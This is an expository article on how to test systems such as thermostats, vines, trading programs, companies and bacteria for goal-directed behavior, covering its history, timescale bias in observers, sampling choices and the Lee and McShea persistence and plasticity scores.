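# Behavioral tests for goal-directedness in very fast and very slow systems

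## What goal-directed behavior is and how it came to be tested

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a certain state by adjusting what it does. A salmon returning to the stream where it hatched has this tendency, and so does a torpedo homing in on a ship. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how to recognize it. AI researchers have taken up the question because knowing a program's goal makes it easier to predict what the program will do in untested situations. In a behavioral test, the tester watches the system from outside, interferes with it, and records whether and how it gets back on course. This is easy enough with a dog chasing a ball, but harder with a system that finishes reacting in less time than a blink or takes a year to react.

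People readily say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, that a climbing vine is looking for a pole, and that an online shop's pricing program is seeking profit. The thermostat switches a heater on and off over minutes. The vine sweeps its growing tip through the air for days until it touches the pole and winds round it. The program changes a price within milliseconds of a rival's change. What could an observer see that would justify describing these systems as having goals?

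The evidence for the thermostat is that the heater runs longer on colder days while the room stays at the same temperature. For the vine, finding a pole once proves little, because a shoot growing at random will sometimes hit one. Stronger evidence would be that vines planted on different sides of the pole reach it more often than chance predicts, and that a shoot changes direction after someone moves the pole. Suppose the observer guesses that the pricing program keeps the shop's share of sales near 30%. Cutting the price after a rival does fits that guess, but it also fits a program that merely copies the rival's price. If the rival instead offers free delivery and leaves its price alone, the copier will do nothing, while a program that protects market share will cut its price. The *candidate goal* is the state or variable that the observer guesses the system is pursuing, here a 30% share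 of sales.

### The vocabulary, worked out on a thermostat

Suppose the thermostat in a small house is set to 20°C. It turns the heater on when the room cools to 19.5°C and off when the room reaches 20.5°C. The *system* is the thermostat and the heater. The *environment* is everything else that affects the temperature, such as the walls, the windows and the weather. The tester chooses where to draw this line, and a different choice can change the test's result.

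Suppose that the heater at full power can keep the room 30 degrees warmer than the outdoors, and that running it part of the time gives a proportional part of that warmth. The room then settles at about

room temperature = outdoor temperature + 30 × (fraction of the time the heater runs)

When it is 5°C outside, the heater runs half the time, which keeps the room 15°C warmer than outdoors, at 20°C. Overnight the outdoor temperature drops to −4°C. If the heater had kept running half the time, the room would have settled at 11°C. Instead, the heater starts to run 80% of the time, and the room stays within half a degree of 20°C. The cold snap is a *disturbance* (many authors say perturbation), an outside influence that would change the candidate variable if the system did nothing about it. The rise from 50% to 80% is *compensation*, a change in the system's actions that cancels some or all of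 a disturbance's effect. Room temperature is a *controlled variable*, a quantity that the system holds near some value by compensating.

A thermostat holds a room's temperature steady through *negative feedback*, in which a deviation causes actions that reduce it. When the room cools, the switch closes and the heater warms the room until the switch opens again. Reversing the switch's wiring makes the feedback positive, so a warm room gets warmer.

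A heater with its thermostat set to 20°C runs when the room is at 12°C and stays off when the room is at 26°C, and the room ends up at 20°C either way. Reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes is *equifinality*, which philosophers often call plasticity. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast it with a leaf in the wind, which goes wherever the wind blows. *Persistence* is the return to a course toward the candidate goal after something has pushed the system off it. If an open window lets the room fall to 17°C, for example, the heater warms it back to 20°C once the window is shut.

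The band from 19.5°C to 20.5°C is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system moves toward from a range of starting points. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, roughly one that lasts only while energy keeps flowing through the system. The band fits this description because the house drifts to the outside temperature without power.

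Having an attractor is a weak condition by itself. A heater on a timer that runs half the time, whatever the weather, would also bring the room back to 20°C after the window incident, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The cold snap distinguishes the two heaters, because the house with the timer cools to 11°C and stays there.

Compensation also has limits. At −15°C outdoors, the heater runs nonstop and the room still gets no warmer than 15°C. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, allows for this by requiring compensation only for disturbances within a certain range. A tester who measured only the room's temperature that night would record a failure. The heater's nonstop running is better evidence.

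### Functions, intentions and consciousness

None of this implies that the thermostat wants anything. Much of the confusion about goals arises because biologists attribute them for different reasons, which Okasha (2022) separates in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. In the mid-20th-century debate, a process had a goal if it reliably reached some endpoint despite disturbances, as a tadpole does when it develops into a frog. Researchers on animal minds set a stricter condition, that the animal must act from an inner representation of what it is after. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test for this uses a rat that has learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter makes the reward unattractive, and if the rat keeps pressing anyway, Dickinson counts the pressing as habit. Evolutionary biologists treat organisms as if they were agents, and by an organism's "goal" they mean what natural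 selection has favored. They say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed pups to avoid wasting resources on them.

Tests of persistence and equifinality measure whether a system reaches an endpoint despite disturbances. An insect flying toward a light can pass these tests and still fall far short of Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed behavior.

A goal in this sense can also differ from a function. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought its function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the benefit was more likely something else that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Someone testing the plankton with a lamp would correctly identify light as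 the controlled variable, but would not learn whether the movement helps them avoid predators. Some things, such as a stag's antlers, have a function but no goal.

A designer's intentions are also a poor guide to a system's goals. Tugby repeats an old example of a weapon that turns out to be organized to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. Similarly, a programmer may write pricing software to maximize profit but end up with software that holds market share steady even when this lowers profit. Applying the test to this software would identify steady market share as its goal.

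In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a chameleon catching a fly. People naturally suppose that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks a flick of its tongue will get it. Bennett says thoughtful people will drop that explanation if a single simple mechanism turns out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement. They can still claim that the tongue reliably ends up where the fly is.

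### From gunnery to plasticity and persistence

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the idea of studying purpose from outside, in machines and animals alike, to a project from the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as reducing the gap between the current state and some other state.

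Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behavior using only an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), leaving aside its internal structure. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes the motion of a thrown stone. Active behavior is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A clock's behavior is not purposeful in this sense because, although people design clocks for a purpose, the hands do not move toward a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behavior is purposeful. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was so vague as to be "operationally largely meaningless". They therefore singled out behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error at each moment guides what the object does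 next. An experimenter can look for this feedback instead of relying on interpretation.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also noticed that speed makes it harder to judge whether behavior is purposeful. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals probably have no time to travel from eye to brain to muscle and correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent about such cases. They write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but then classify the snake's strike as purposeful behavior without it. The strike is easier to assess over a longer observation. A single strike contains no correction, so a tester who films only one will find no persistence. Over a hundred strikes, the snake's aim follows the frog from place to place, and the tester can measure equifinality.

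A system can also have feedback and still fail to reach its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, who spills a glass of water while lifting it to drink.

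Meanwhile, in biology, Russell's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945) counted the use of different means to the same end among the marks of purposive activity. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff made this idea stricter with his concept of directive correlation. An action and a circumstance are directively correlated when both depend on some earlier event, and when each value of the circumstance is paired with the particular action that leads to the goal. In the house, the earlier event is the arrival of cold air, which increases heat loss and, by cooling the room, makes the heater run longer. An outdoor temperature of 5°C is paired with 50% running time and −4°C with 80%, and both pairs give 20°C. The matching shows the goal, because if the running times were swapped, the house would end up at 11°C or 29°C. The definition is demanding because it depends on what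 would have happened with the wrong pairing, which a tester who only watches a well-run house never sees.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite emphasized plasticity, which is greater the more varied the circumstances in which a system reaches its goal. A tester can roughly measure this by counting those circumstances. Tugby traces to Israel Scheffler and other critics the objection that accounts of this kind rely on having watched similar systems succeed, so they give no clear answer about a system that never reaches its goal, like the machine that keeps overshooting its light. Ernest Nagel then treated persistence and plasticity together as the marks of a goal-directed system. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%, and he added a condition to exclude the marble in the bowl.

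### What a system does and how it is built

Philosophers divide these accounts into behavioral ones, which define goal-directedness by what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which define it by how the system is built. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, place Sommerhoff and Braithwaite among the behavioral accounts, and Nagel and the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues among the mechanistic ones. Rosenblueth and colleagues, however, called their own method behavioristic. Both labels partly fit, because the method considers only inputs and outputs, but its criterion, negative feedback, is a claim about a path that signals take. A tester can often detect such a path without examining the system's internals, by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the system's actions oppose the change. The psychologist William Powers later developed this into a formal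 test.

Okasha thinks that the behavioral tradition has failed because a system's actual behavior fits too many goals. He would instead look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. Nagel had argued that nobody can see the program inside an organism, so judgments about its goals must rest on behavior. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. He is right about the confusion, but a tester is asking how people can tell, and for that purpose Nagel's point still holds. Okasha's objection that behavior fits too many goals is harder to answer, and it explains why a single disturbance, like the rival's price cut, is seldom enough to show that a system has a particular goal.

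Researchers can sometimes look inside an AI program as well as watch its behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that they need to do both, because an agent may fail at a task for lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves it. They had a language model navigate a grid toward a target, and from its internal activity they could decode a rough map of its position and the target's. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) report a negative result in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that very different weights can produce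 the same behavior, so there is no standard sign of a goal to look for inside a network.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Raw weights are among the hardest parts of a network to interpret, whereas Arghal and colleagues interpreted activity in one model on one task where they already knew the goal. Neither team offers a way to identify an unfamiliar system's goal by examining its internals.

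Lee and McShea suggest measuring persistence and plasticity as matters of degree instead of seeking a definition of goal-directedness. They set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. Their approach suits testers who have little more than records of behavior.

Testers of very fast and very slow systems often can't inspect the mechanism that produces the behavior. A shop keeps its pricing code secret, so an outsider sees only prices with time stamps. Even the code would do little to settle whether the program is goal-directed if it mostly reacts to other programs that react to it. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the standard formal models become very hard to compute with just two mice pursuing the same cheese and responding to each other. In a company, the mechanism is spread over staff, contracts, habits and software, and much of it may be replaced before the company has corrected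 a single deviation. But a botanist can cut a vine open, and an AI developer has the weights of its own model.

Goal-directedness needs to be tested because impressions of it are unreliable. Okasha cites psychological studies that suggest people have a built-in bias toward seeing purpose where there is none, and playback speed probably adds to this bias. A vine that seems to do nothing in the garden seems to grope for its pole in a time-lapse film, though only the speed has changed.

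The feedback loop, by contrast, has its own speed. Looking back on the 1943 paper in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch observed that every such system has a closed path and a natural period, the time a signal needs to travel round it. Someone who watches the house for ten seconds, or reads its thermometer once a month, will see no compensation.

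## Choosing how long and how often to observe

The tester has to decide how long to watch the system and how often to take a reading before the results can mean much. Intuition is unreliable here, because people judge how purposeful something is partly by how fast it moves.

### How speed misleads observers

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies of this effect. The studies asked people about consciousness, thought, intelligence and intention, which go well beyond goal-directedness. Still, an observer who sees nothing like intention in a slow vine is unlikely to test it for a goal.

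In the first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock for how fast each seemed to move and how much of a mind it seemed to have. The further something's speed was from human speed, the less mind people attributed to it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three groups. On a mind scale that went up to 115, humans were rated 108 and vines 18. Vines have no brains, so people may have been right to rate them lower, but the pattern also held among the animals alone. A curve that peaked at middling speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in the animals' mind ratings, compared with 6% for a straight line.

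The second study varied speed directly. Sixty-three students watched nine films of robots, toy figures and moving shapes. At medium speed, the movements had about the rhythm of an adult walking. The slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed and the fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times. Students attributed the most mind to the medium versions and the least to the fast ones. The effect size (eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that speed accounts for) was 0.15. One weakness is that the slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones only 3, so students had much less time to watch the fast ones.

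In the third study, actors walked down a city street at about 2.4, 4.9 or 7.3 kilometers an hour. Speed had a larger effect here (0.26), and viewers again attributed the most mind to the walker at normal speed. The fourth study is the most telling for a tester because it changed only the speed of the people in the background. An animated purple blob oozed down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle, and it behaved the same way at the same speed in every version. Viewers attributed more mind to the blob when the people in the background moved at its pace. This effect was small (0.04) and only just reached statistical significance.

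Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, think the walkers at normal speed were more likable. They point out that the earlier questions were all about good qualities, such as being smart. Scheming also requires a mind, so if normal speed made people see more mind, normal walkers should have looked more scheming, but they looked less scheming. In the main experiment, with 96 students, normal walkers scored highest on positive traits (4.59 out of 7, against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones) and lowest on negative traits (3.92, against 4.21 and 4.46). General liking accounted for about 63% of the link between unusual speed and negative traits but only 22% of the link with positive ones, so it can't fully explain the results. The study tested only human walkers, and its explanation may not apply to robots and blobs.

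A student thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others* (Zhuzha, 2011), found no effect of speed. Zhuzha objected that hardly anyone walks as slowly or as fast as the actors in the 2007 films, so she filmed walkers at normal speeds of 3.92, 4.66 and 5.72 kilometers an hour. The 64 participants gave their minds almost identical ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. With about 20 people per speed, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Zhuzha had also cleared the street of other pedestrians, and if the blob study is right, viewers judge a walker's speed against theirs. We therefore can't tell from her result whether the bias requires extreme speeds or only other pedestrians for comparison.

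Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, tested the effect of speeding movement up, but not of slowing it down. Viewers described the movements of stick figures in writing, and the researchers scored the descriptions for intention from 0 to 5. Speeding up the figures cut the score from 1.48 to 0.54 when they bounced about at random, but only from 2.40 to 2.14 when they chased or led each other. When one figure seemed to trick or tease the other, the drop was too small to be sure of. Speed seems to affect people's judgments most when the movement gives few other signs of intention.

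The bias looks real at speeds well outside the human range, though its cause is unsettled. None of these experiments used speeds close to those of a trading program or a company, at which an unaided observer sees no movement. So a tester of such systems always works from a record and has to choose the speed at which to view it.

### The slow-motion analogy

Some people use this same bias to explain the risks of advanced AI. They show an extreme slow-motion film in which people barely move while a train comes to a stop, and say that people would look this way to a very fast AI, much as plants look to people. The largest estimate of the speed difference comes from comparing a computer chip, which switches about a billion times a second, with a brain cell, which fires about a hundred times a second. The chip is ten million times faster, so one second for a person would be about 116 days for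 the AI. A more cautious estimate assumes that the AI thinks a hundred times faster than a person, so one second would be a little under two minutes.

The analogy helps loosen the assumption that human pace is the natural one, but it omits two limits on how fast an AI system can pursue a goal. First, a large AI model needs an enormous number of switching operations for each step, so it thinks much more slowly than its chip switches. Second, faster thinking does not make physical action equally fast. Moving a drone a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the drone's motors and frame could not withstand it. An AI that needs a person's signature also has to wait for that person to sign.

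Defenders of the analogy reply that an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once and can sometimes avoid the slow steps. This holds for trading, sending messages and writing code, but much less for building a factory.

How long and how often to observe depends on the speed of the whole feedback loop, including its slowest part. Suppose a program decides in one millisecond how much stock a shop should order, but delivery takes two weeks. The loop that keeps the shelves full works over weeks, so a tester who records it for a minute will see one order and no correction, however often they take measurements. The same program may also change prices within milliseconds, which is a separate loop that needs its own record.

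### The time constant

The *time constant* is the time a system takes to correct about 63% of a deviation. The odd percentage comes from the simplest kind of correction, in which the system works in proportion to the error that remains. It moves quickly at first and more slowly as it gets close. If τ (the Greek letter tau) is the time constant, then

share of the deviation corrected after time t = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

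where e is about 2.718. When t equals τ, this comes to 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

| Time since the disturbance | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.3 time constants | 26% |
| 1 time constant | 63% |
| 2 time constants | 86% |
| 3 time constants | 95% |
| 5 time constants | 99% |

The tester needs a rough value of τ before planning the main recording, and a short pilot recording is usually enough for a first estimate. If something knocks the system off course during the pilot, the tester times how long it takes to return 63% of the way. Otherwise, the tester can estimate τ from ordinary small fluctuations. In a system of this simple kind, disturbed by many small unrelated events, the correlation between two readings falls to about 37% when they are one time constant apart. Knowing the parts of the loop also helps with the estimate. For example, a company whose board reviews its debt once a year will not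 correct that debt in a week. If the main recording gives a very different τ, the tester plans again with the new value.

Some systems don't follow the curve. The house thermostat runs its heater at full power until the room is warm, so the warming hardly slows near the target. If the room closes 63% of a three-degree gap in 40 minutes, it closes 95% in about an hour, rather than the two hours expected from the table. Other systems overshoot and swing back. The time to the first 63% is still a usable unit for them, but the tester has to measure the rest of the recovery instead of reading it off the table.

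Once τ is known, the plan is to take several readings within each time constant, perhaps ten, and to keep recording for at least three to five time constants after a disturbance. That captures one recovery, which can be luck, so a serious test needs many recoveries and a correspondingly longer record. The disturbance must also suit the loop's speed, because a loop can't correct a push that ends before it reacts.

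The tester then divides every time by the system's time constant, τ. A trading program that recovers in 4 milliseconds with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, and a company that recovers in 20 years with a time constant of 10 years, have both taken two time constants. Their recoveries can then lie on the same curve, even if their mechanisms have nothing in common, and the tester can compare how well they correct errors without penalizing the company for being slow.

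### A record that is too short

Suppose a company tends to keep its debt at 40% of the value of its assets, and buying a rival pushes the figure to 60%. The company corrects such deviations with a time constant of ten years. An analyst with accounts for the next three years, or 0.3 time constants, would see it correct about 26% of the deviation, which brings its debt down to 54.8%. Getting 95% of the way back, to 41%, would take about 30 years.

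The company may have a debt goal even though it is still nearly 15 points away from 40%, but the analyst can't safely guess that goal from these accounts. A company heading for 40% with a ten-year time constant would report 58.1%, 56.4% and 54.8% over the three years. A company heading for 50% with a time constant of about four years would report 57.8%, 56.1% and 54.8%. Over this period, the two never differ by more than about 0.3 points, which ordinary ups and downs in the business would easily hide. Monthly accounts would help a little by averaging out some of the noise, but the two paths only separate clearly later. After ten years, the first company is at 47% and the second at 51%.

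Over a 30-year wait, the company may replace its managers, its lenders and the software that plans its borrowing, so the analyst has to argue that one system produced the whole record. Pooling data from many similar companies that suffered similar shocks is quicker, but the analyst then has to assume that the companies share a goal and a time constant.

### Readings that are too far apart

Taking readings too rarely can create a pattern that isn't there. Suppose that on a mild day the thermostat's heater cycles on and off every 50 minutes, and the room drifts between 19.5°C and 20.5°C in step with it. If someone reads the thermometer once an hour, each reading falls 10 minutes later in the cycle than the one before, so the sequence starts again after five readings. The readings show a smooth, slow swing that repeats every five hours, although the house has no five-hour rhythm. This is *aliasing*,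 a false slow pattern that comes from sampling a fast one too rarely. It also makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn slowly backward. A reading every 50 minutes would hide the cycle completely, because it would always fall at the same point and the temperature would seem constant.

A tester could easily mistake the five-hour swing for a sluggish loop that overshoots its target, and fitting a time constant to it would give hours instead of minutes. To avoid aliasing, the tester has to sample more than twice in each cycle of the fastest pattern present, which in this house means more often than every 25 minutes. Sampling five or ten times per cycle shows the shape better. Changing the sampling interval is an easy way to check for aliasing, because only a real rhythm keeps its period. With a reading every 55 minutes, the five-hour swing becomes one of about nine hours. The interval also affects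 scores for persistence, since a coarse record leaves out the small detours and corrections between readings.

Averaging hides fast behavior. Suppose a trading program's goal is to hold no shares after each deal. A customer sells it 1,000 shares, and it resells them so that its holding decays exponentially with a time constant of 2 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds, it has about 7 left. Its average holding over the whole second is only 2 shares (1,000 × 0.002), so a chart of one-second averages barely shows the 1,000-share disturbance or its correction.

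The tester could wrongly conclude from that flat line that nobody disturbed the program, or that the holding is a fixed quantity that nothing needs to control. Totals for the second would help, because they would show 1,000 shares bought and 1,000 sold. But they wouldn't show which came first, and the case for compensation depends on the sales following the purchase. A single snapshot taken each second would have only roughly a 1% chance of catching the disturbance, because the program is visibly off course for about 10 milliseconds.

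For this program, ten readings per time constant means one every 0.2 milliseconds. If the purchases and sales come from different computers, their clocks must agree to within a fraction of a millisecond, or the response may seem to come before the disturbance. Record length is hardly an issue, since one second covers 500 time constants. The company's yearly accounts are frequent enough, but no analyst has enough years of them.

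Averaging helps as long as the averaging period is much shorter than the time constant of the loop the tester is looking for. A daily average, for example, removes a lot of meaningless jitter from measurements of a system that takes years to correct itself. Averaging before sampling also weakens false patterns. In the house, hourly averages would shrink the false five-hour swing to about a sixth of its size.

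### Background conditions that move

The timescale also determines what counts as background. The outdoor temperature is effectively fixed over ten minutes, but over a day it is the main disturbance to the thermostat. The 20°C setting stays fixed all day but may change over a few years. Suppose the family turns the thermostat down a degree after any winter in which heating costs more than $1,500, and up again after a cheap one. A tester with a week of readings will correctly find that the house controls its temperature, while a tester with twenty years of bills will find that the household controls its heating costs, partly by adjusting the temperature setting.

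Both findings are right, because they describe different loops, a fast one inside a slow one. They would conflict only if the testers left out the timescale. "The house keeps its temperature at 20°C" is true over a week but not over twenty years. Managers who adjust a pricing program's target every quarter create the same arrangement.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build a theory of biological agency around this kind of dependence. Drawing on earlier work on biological organization, they start from the idea that every constraint in a living thing has two timescales, the time over which it shapes some other process and the longer time over which the organism has to make or repair it. An enzyme stays practically unchanged while it speeds up a single reaction, but over a longer period it wears out and the cell has to replace it. They argue that in a living system these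 dependencies run in a circle, because fast processes rely on slow structures, and the slow structures last only because other processes keep renewing them.

López-Díaz and Gershenson turn this into a test procedure. The investigator first declares the phenomenon, the time window, the variables and the boundary of the system. The investigator then separates the structures that persist over that window from the faster processes they shape, and estimates how long each structure acts and how fast it decays and is renewed. After disturbing the structures and checking whether the system restores them, the investigator repeats the analysis with other time windows and boundaries. If the answer changes a lot, the investigator restates the target more carefully.

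Most of this is useful for a purely behavioral test, except the requirement that a system renew itself. Declaring the window in advance keeps a tester from trying timescales until something looks like a goal, and repeating the test across windows would have caught the nested loops in the house. López-Díaz and Gershenson require self-renewal because they think returning to a stable state is too easy a test of agency, since a flame or a thermostat can do it. They reserve goal-directedness for systems that keep themselves viable. The thermostat meets the behavioral standard but fails theirs, because people chose its setting and people repair it. This disagreement is about what "goal-directedness" should mean, so recordings of room temperature can't settle it. López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposed measures are also mostly untried. They call the program preliminary and offer its example cases as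 a way to see whether the measures can tell systems apart.

A recording should start well before the disturbance and include any warning the system could have picked up, because their theory says that an agent, unlike a simple regulator, acts on what is likely to happen before it happens. For example, a household that lights the stove when it hears a frost forecast compensates before the room has cooled. A tester who starts recording when the frost arrives will see a steady room and a stove already burning, and may miss the connection between the stove and the frost.

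### Replaying a record at another speed

Playing a good record faster or slower is an easy way to find behavior worth testing. A time-lapse film of a vine can show that its tip sweeps in circles, and a slowed chart of the trading program can show that its sales follow the purchase by a millisecond. The viewer can then make a guess about the candidate goal and choose a disturbance to test that guess.

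Caruso and colleagues found that slow motion made actions look more deliberate, but their sports experiment used only one clip, of an American football tackle, and non-expert viewers. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, later showed 80 elite English officials clips of 60 incidents at normal or quarter speed. The officials had no such bias. They called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion did help them tell the incidents apart, as they judged yellow-card offenses less severely and red-card offenses more severely than at normal speed. But *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion led referees to give harsher penalties, so expertise may not fully protect against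 bias.

The English experiment also illustrates a risk of replaying records. Every clip lasted six seconds on the screen, so the slow ones covered only a second and a half of play and left out most of the build-up. *Time and video speed perception* gives the rule that the original duration is the clip's duration multiplied by its speed, so five seconds of film at double speed covers ten seconds of events. It is unclear whether viewers do anything like this calculation in their heads. With an on-screen clock marked in real time and in time constants, they don't need to.

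Replaying a recording more slowly can't recover what the recording missed. If the readings are one-second averages, slowing them down a thousandfold only keeps each average on the screen for longer, and any smooth movement the software draws between two readings wasn't observed. Replay also can't show how the system would have responded to a different disturbance, which is the evidence needed to tell a program that protects market share from one that copies its rival's prices. If people have to judge a film by eye, the tester can show the same events to different viewers at different speeds and check whether they agree. Calculating the correction from the readings is better still, because the result doesn't depend on playback speed.

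## Measuring persistence and equifinality from recorded paths

A good recording can contain evidence of goal-directedness even if nobody has interfered with the system. Small currents push a swimming bacterium off course and customers disturb a trading program's holdings, so the tester can count how often the system heads back. Lee and McShea turn these counts into two scores, one for persistence and one for equifinality. They treat every point on a path as a place the system might have been pushed to, so the tester can ignore what the disturbances were but must know where the candidate goal lies and whether each move brought the system closer to it.

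### Persistence, corrected for chance

Suppose a cleaning robot in a long corridor moves one meter at a time and stops when it reaches its charger. A tester records four runs.

| Starting distance | Moves toward the charger | Moves away | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 | 1 | 4 m |
| 4 m | 5 | 1 | 6 m |
| 6 m | 8 | 2 | 10 m |
| 8 m | 10 | 2 | 12 m |

In total, 26 of the 32 moves (81%) went toward the charger. That figure flatters the robot, because one that tossed a coin before every move would still go the right way about half the time. Lee and McShea therefore define persistence as

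P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share of moves toward the goal that chance alone would produce. P is 1 if every move goes toward the goal and 0 if the system does no better than chance. With R = 0.5, the robot's persistence is (0.8125 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.63.

R depends on the surroundings. A bacterium near the edge of a dish tends to move toward food in the middle whether or not it senses the food, because the edge blocks the other directions. On a grid that allows only steps up, down, left and right, a system directly in line with its goal has one good move out of four, so R is 0.25. In a corner opposite the goal, every possible move is a good one, so R is 1 and the formula is undefined. This is reasonable because moves that the walls force on a system are no evidence about its goal. Lee and McShea divide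 the space into zones where conditions are roughly the same and calculate R and P for each zone.

### Equifinality as directness

Lee and McShea think it is too easy a test to ask only whether a system reaches its goal from different starting points. In one or two dimensions, even a system that wanders at random will eventually reach any given point if nothing blocks it. They ask instead how much longer the path becomes when the system starts further away. Their score, which they call plasticity, is

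Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph of path length against starting distance. A system that always heads straight for its goal travels one extra meter for each extra meter of starting distance, so S and Q are both 1. When several runs start from about the same distance, Lee and McShea use the median path length, because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but can be longer without limit.

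Their instructions require the line to pass through zero. To get the slope for the robot, the tester multiplies each starting distance by its path length, adds up the products (188), and divides by the sum of the squared starting distances (120). That gives S = 1.57 and Q = 0.64.

The robot's two scores are almost equal because it takes equal steps along a line and every run ends at the charger. The number of good moves minus the number of bad ones therefore always equals the starting distance. P is then the total starting distance divided by the total path length, 20/32, and Q compares the same quantities with more weight on the long runs. The scores separate when steps differ in size or direction. Lee and McShea imagine someone who always has the goal in mind but zigzags toward it, so that nearly every step helps, but only slightly. This person has high persistence and a low Q. Someone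 who mostly shuffles about aimlessly but occasionally dashes straight for the goal has low persistence and a high Q.

### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a plate

Lee and McShea first tried the scores on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily along its length. *E. coli* steers by swimming on for longer when conditions improve. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, split the channel into 11 bands and set R at 0.5. In a typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52%) went toward the chemical. Persistence was about 0.04 in most bands.

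With so many moves, even a bias this small could be real. If the moves were independent, the result in that band would be about seven standard errors from zero. But a bacterium that is swimming one way will probably still be doing so half a second later, and *Too Few, Too Many, or Just Right?* points out that successive positions in detailed tracking data are often not independent. If ten moves in a row carried only as much information as one, the result would be little more than two standard errors from zero. The consistency of the result is better evidence, since persistence was positive on each of three days in all nine bands other than the two at the ends.

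Lost data can easily distort the persistence score, as the end bands show. The score was −0.008 at the end with the most chemical and 0.157 at the other. Lee and McShea had discarded every track shorter than two seconds, and they think this explains both values. Near the attractive end, bacteria heading toward the chemical soon left the camera's view, so many of their moves toward it were not counted. At the far end, the bacteria that left were swimming away from the chemical, so discarding their short tracks probably raised the score there to about four times the typical one.

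To calculate Q, Lee and McShea drew an imaginary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of the bacteria that reached it. Q was 0.714 for one line and 0.502 for another nearer the attractive end. These values are surprisingly high for bacteria that went the right way only 52% of the time. With equal steps and complete records, Q would be close to P, about 0.04.

Much of the gap probably comes from leaving out the bacteria that never reached the line. Suppose the cleaning robot tosses a coin to choose the direction of each one-meter move, and the recording stops after four moves. If it starts two meters from the charger, it arrives in two moves a quarter of the time and in exactly four moves an eighth of the time. If it starts four meters away, it arrives only when all four tosses send it toward the charger, or once in 16 runs. A tester who keeps only the successful runs will find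 median paths of two and four meters and give the robot a perfect Q of 1, even though it moves at random. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their data favor short paths but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope, though the robot example suggests such a bias.

In the other demonstration, a person used one fingertip to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person started at the center of a 17-by-9 grid, with points about 2.5 centimeters apart, and moved the fingertip along the grid lines until they found the heat. Lee and McShea moved the source and repeated this 40 times. At distances of up to 12 grid units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was highest within four units of the source, which is about as far away as the person could feel any warmth.

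The correction for chance matters a lot here. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65%) brought the finger closer. Random moves on that part of the grid would have done so only 38% of the time, so P was 0.44. If Lee and McShea had assumed a chance rate of 50%, P would have been 0.31. At the largest distances, the scores ranged from −0.24 to a perfect 1.00, but the 1.00 came from just two moves.

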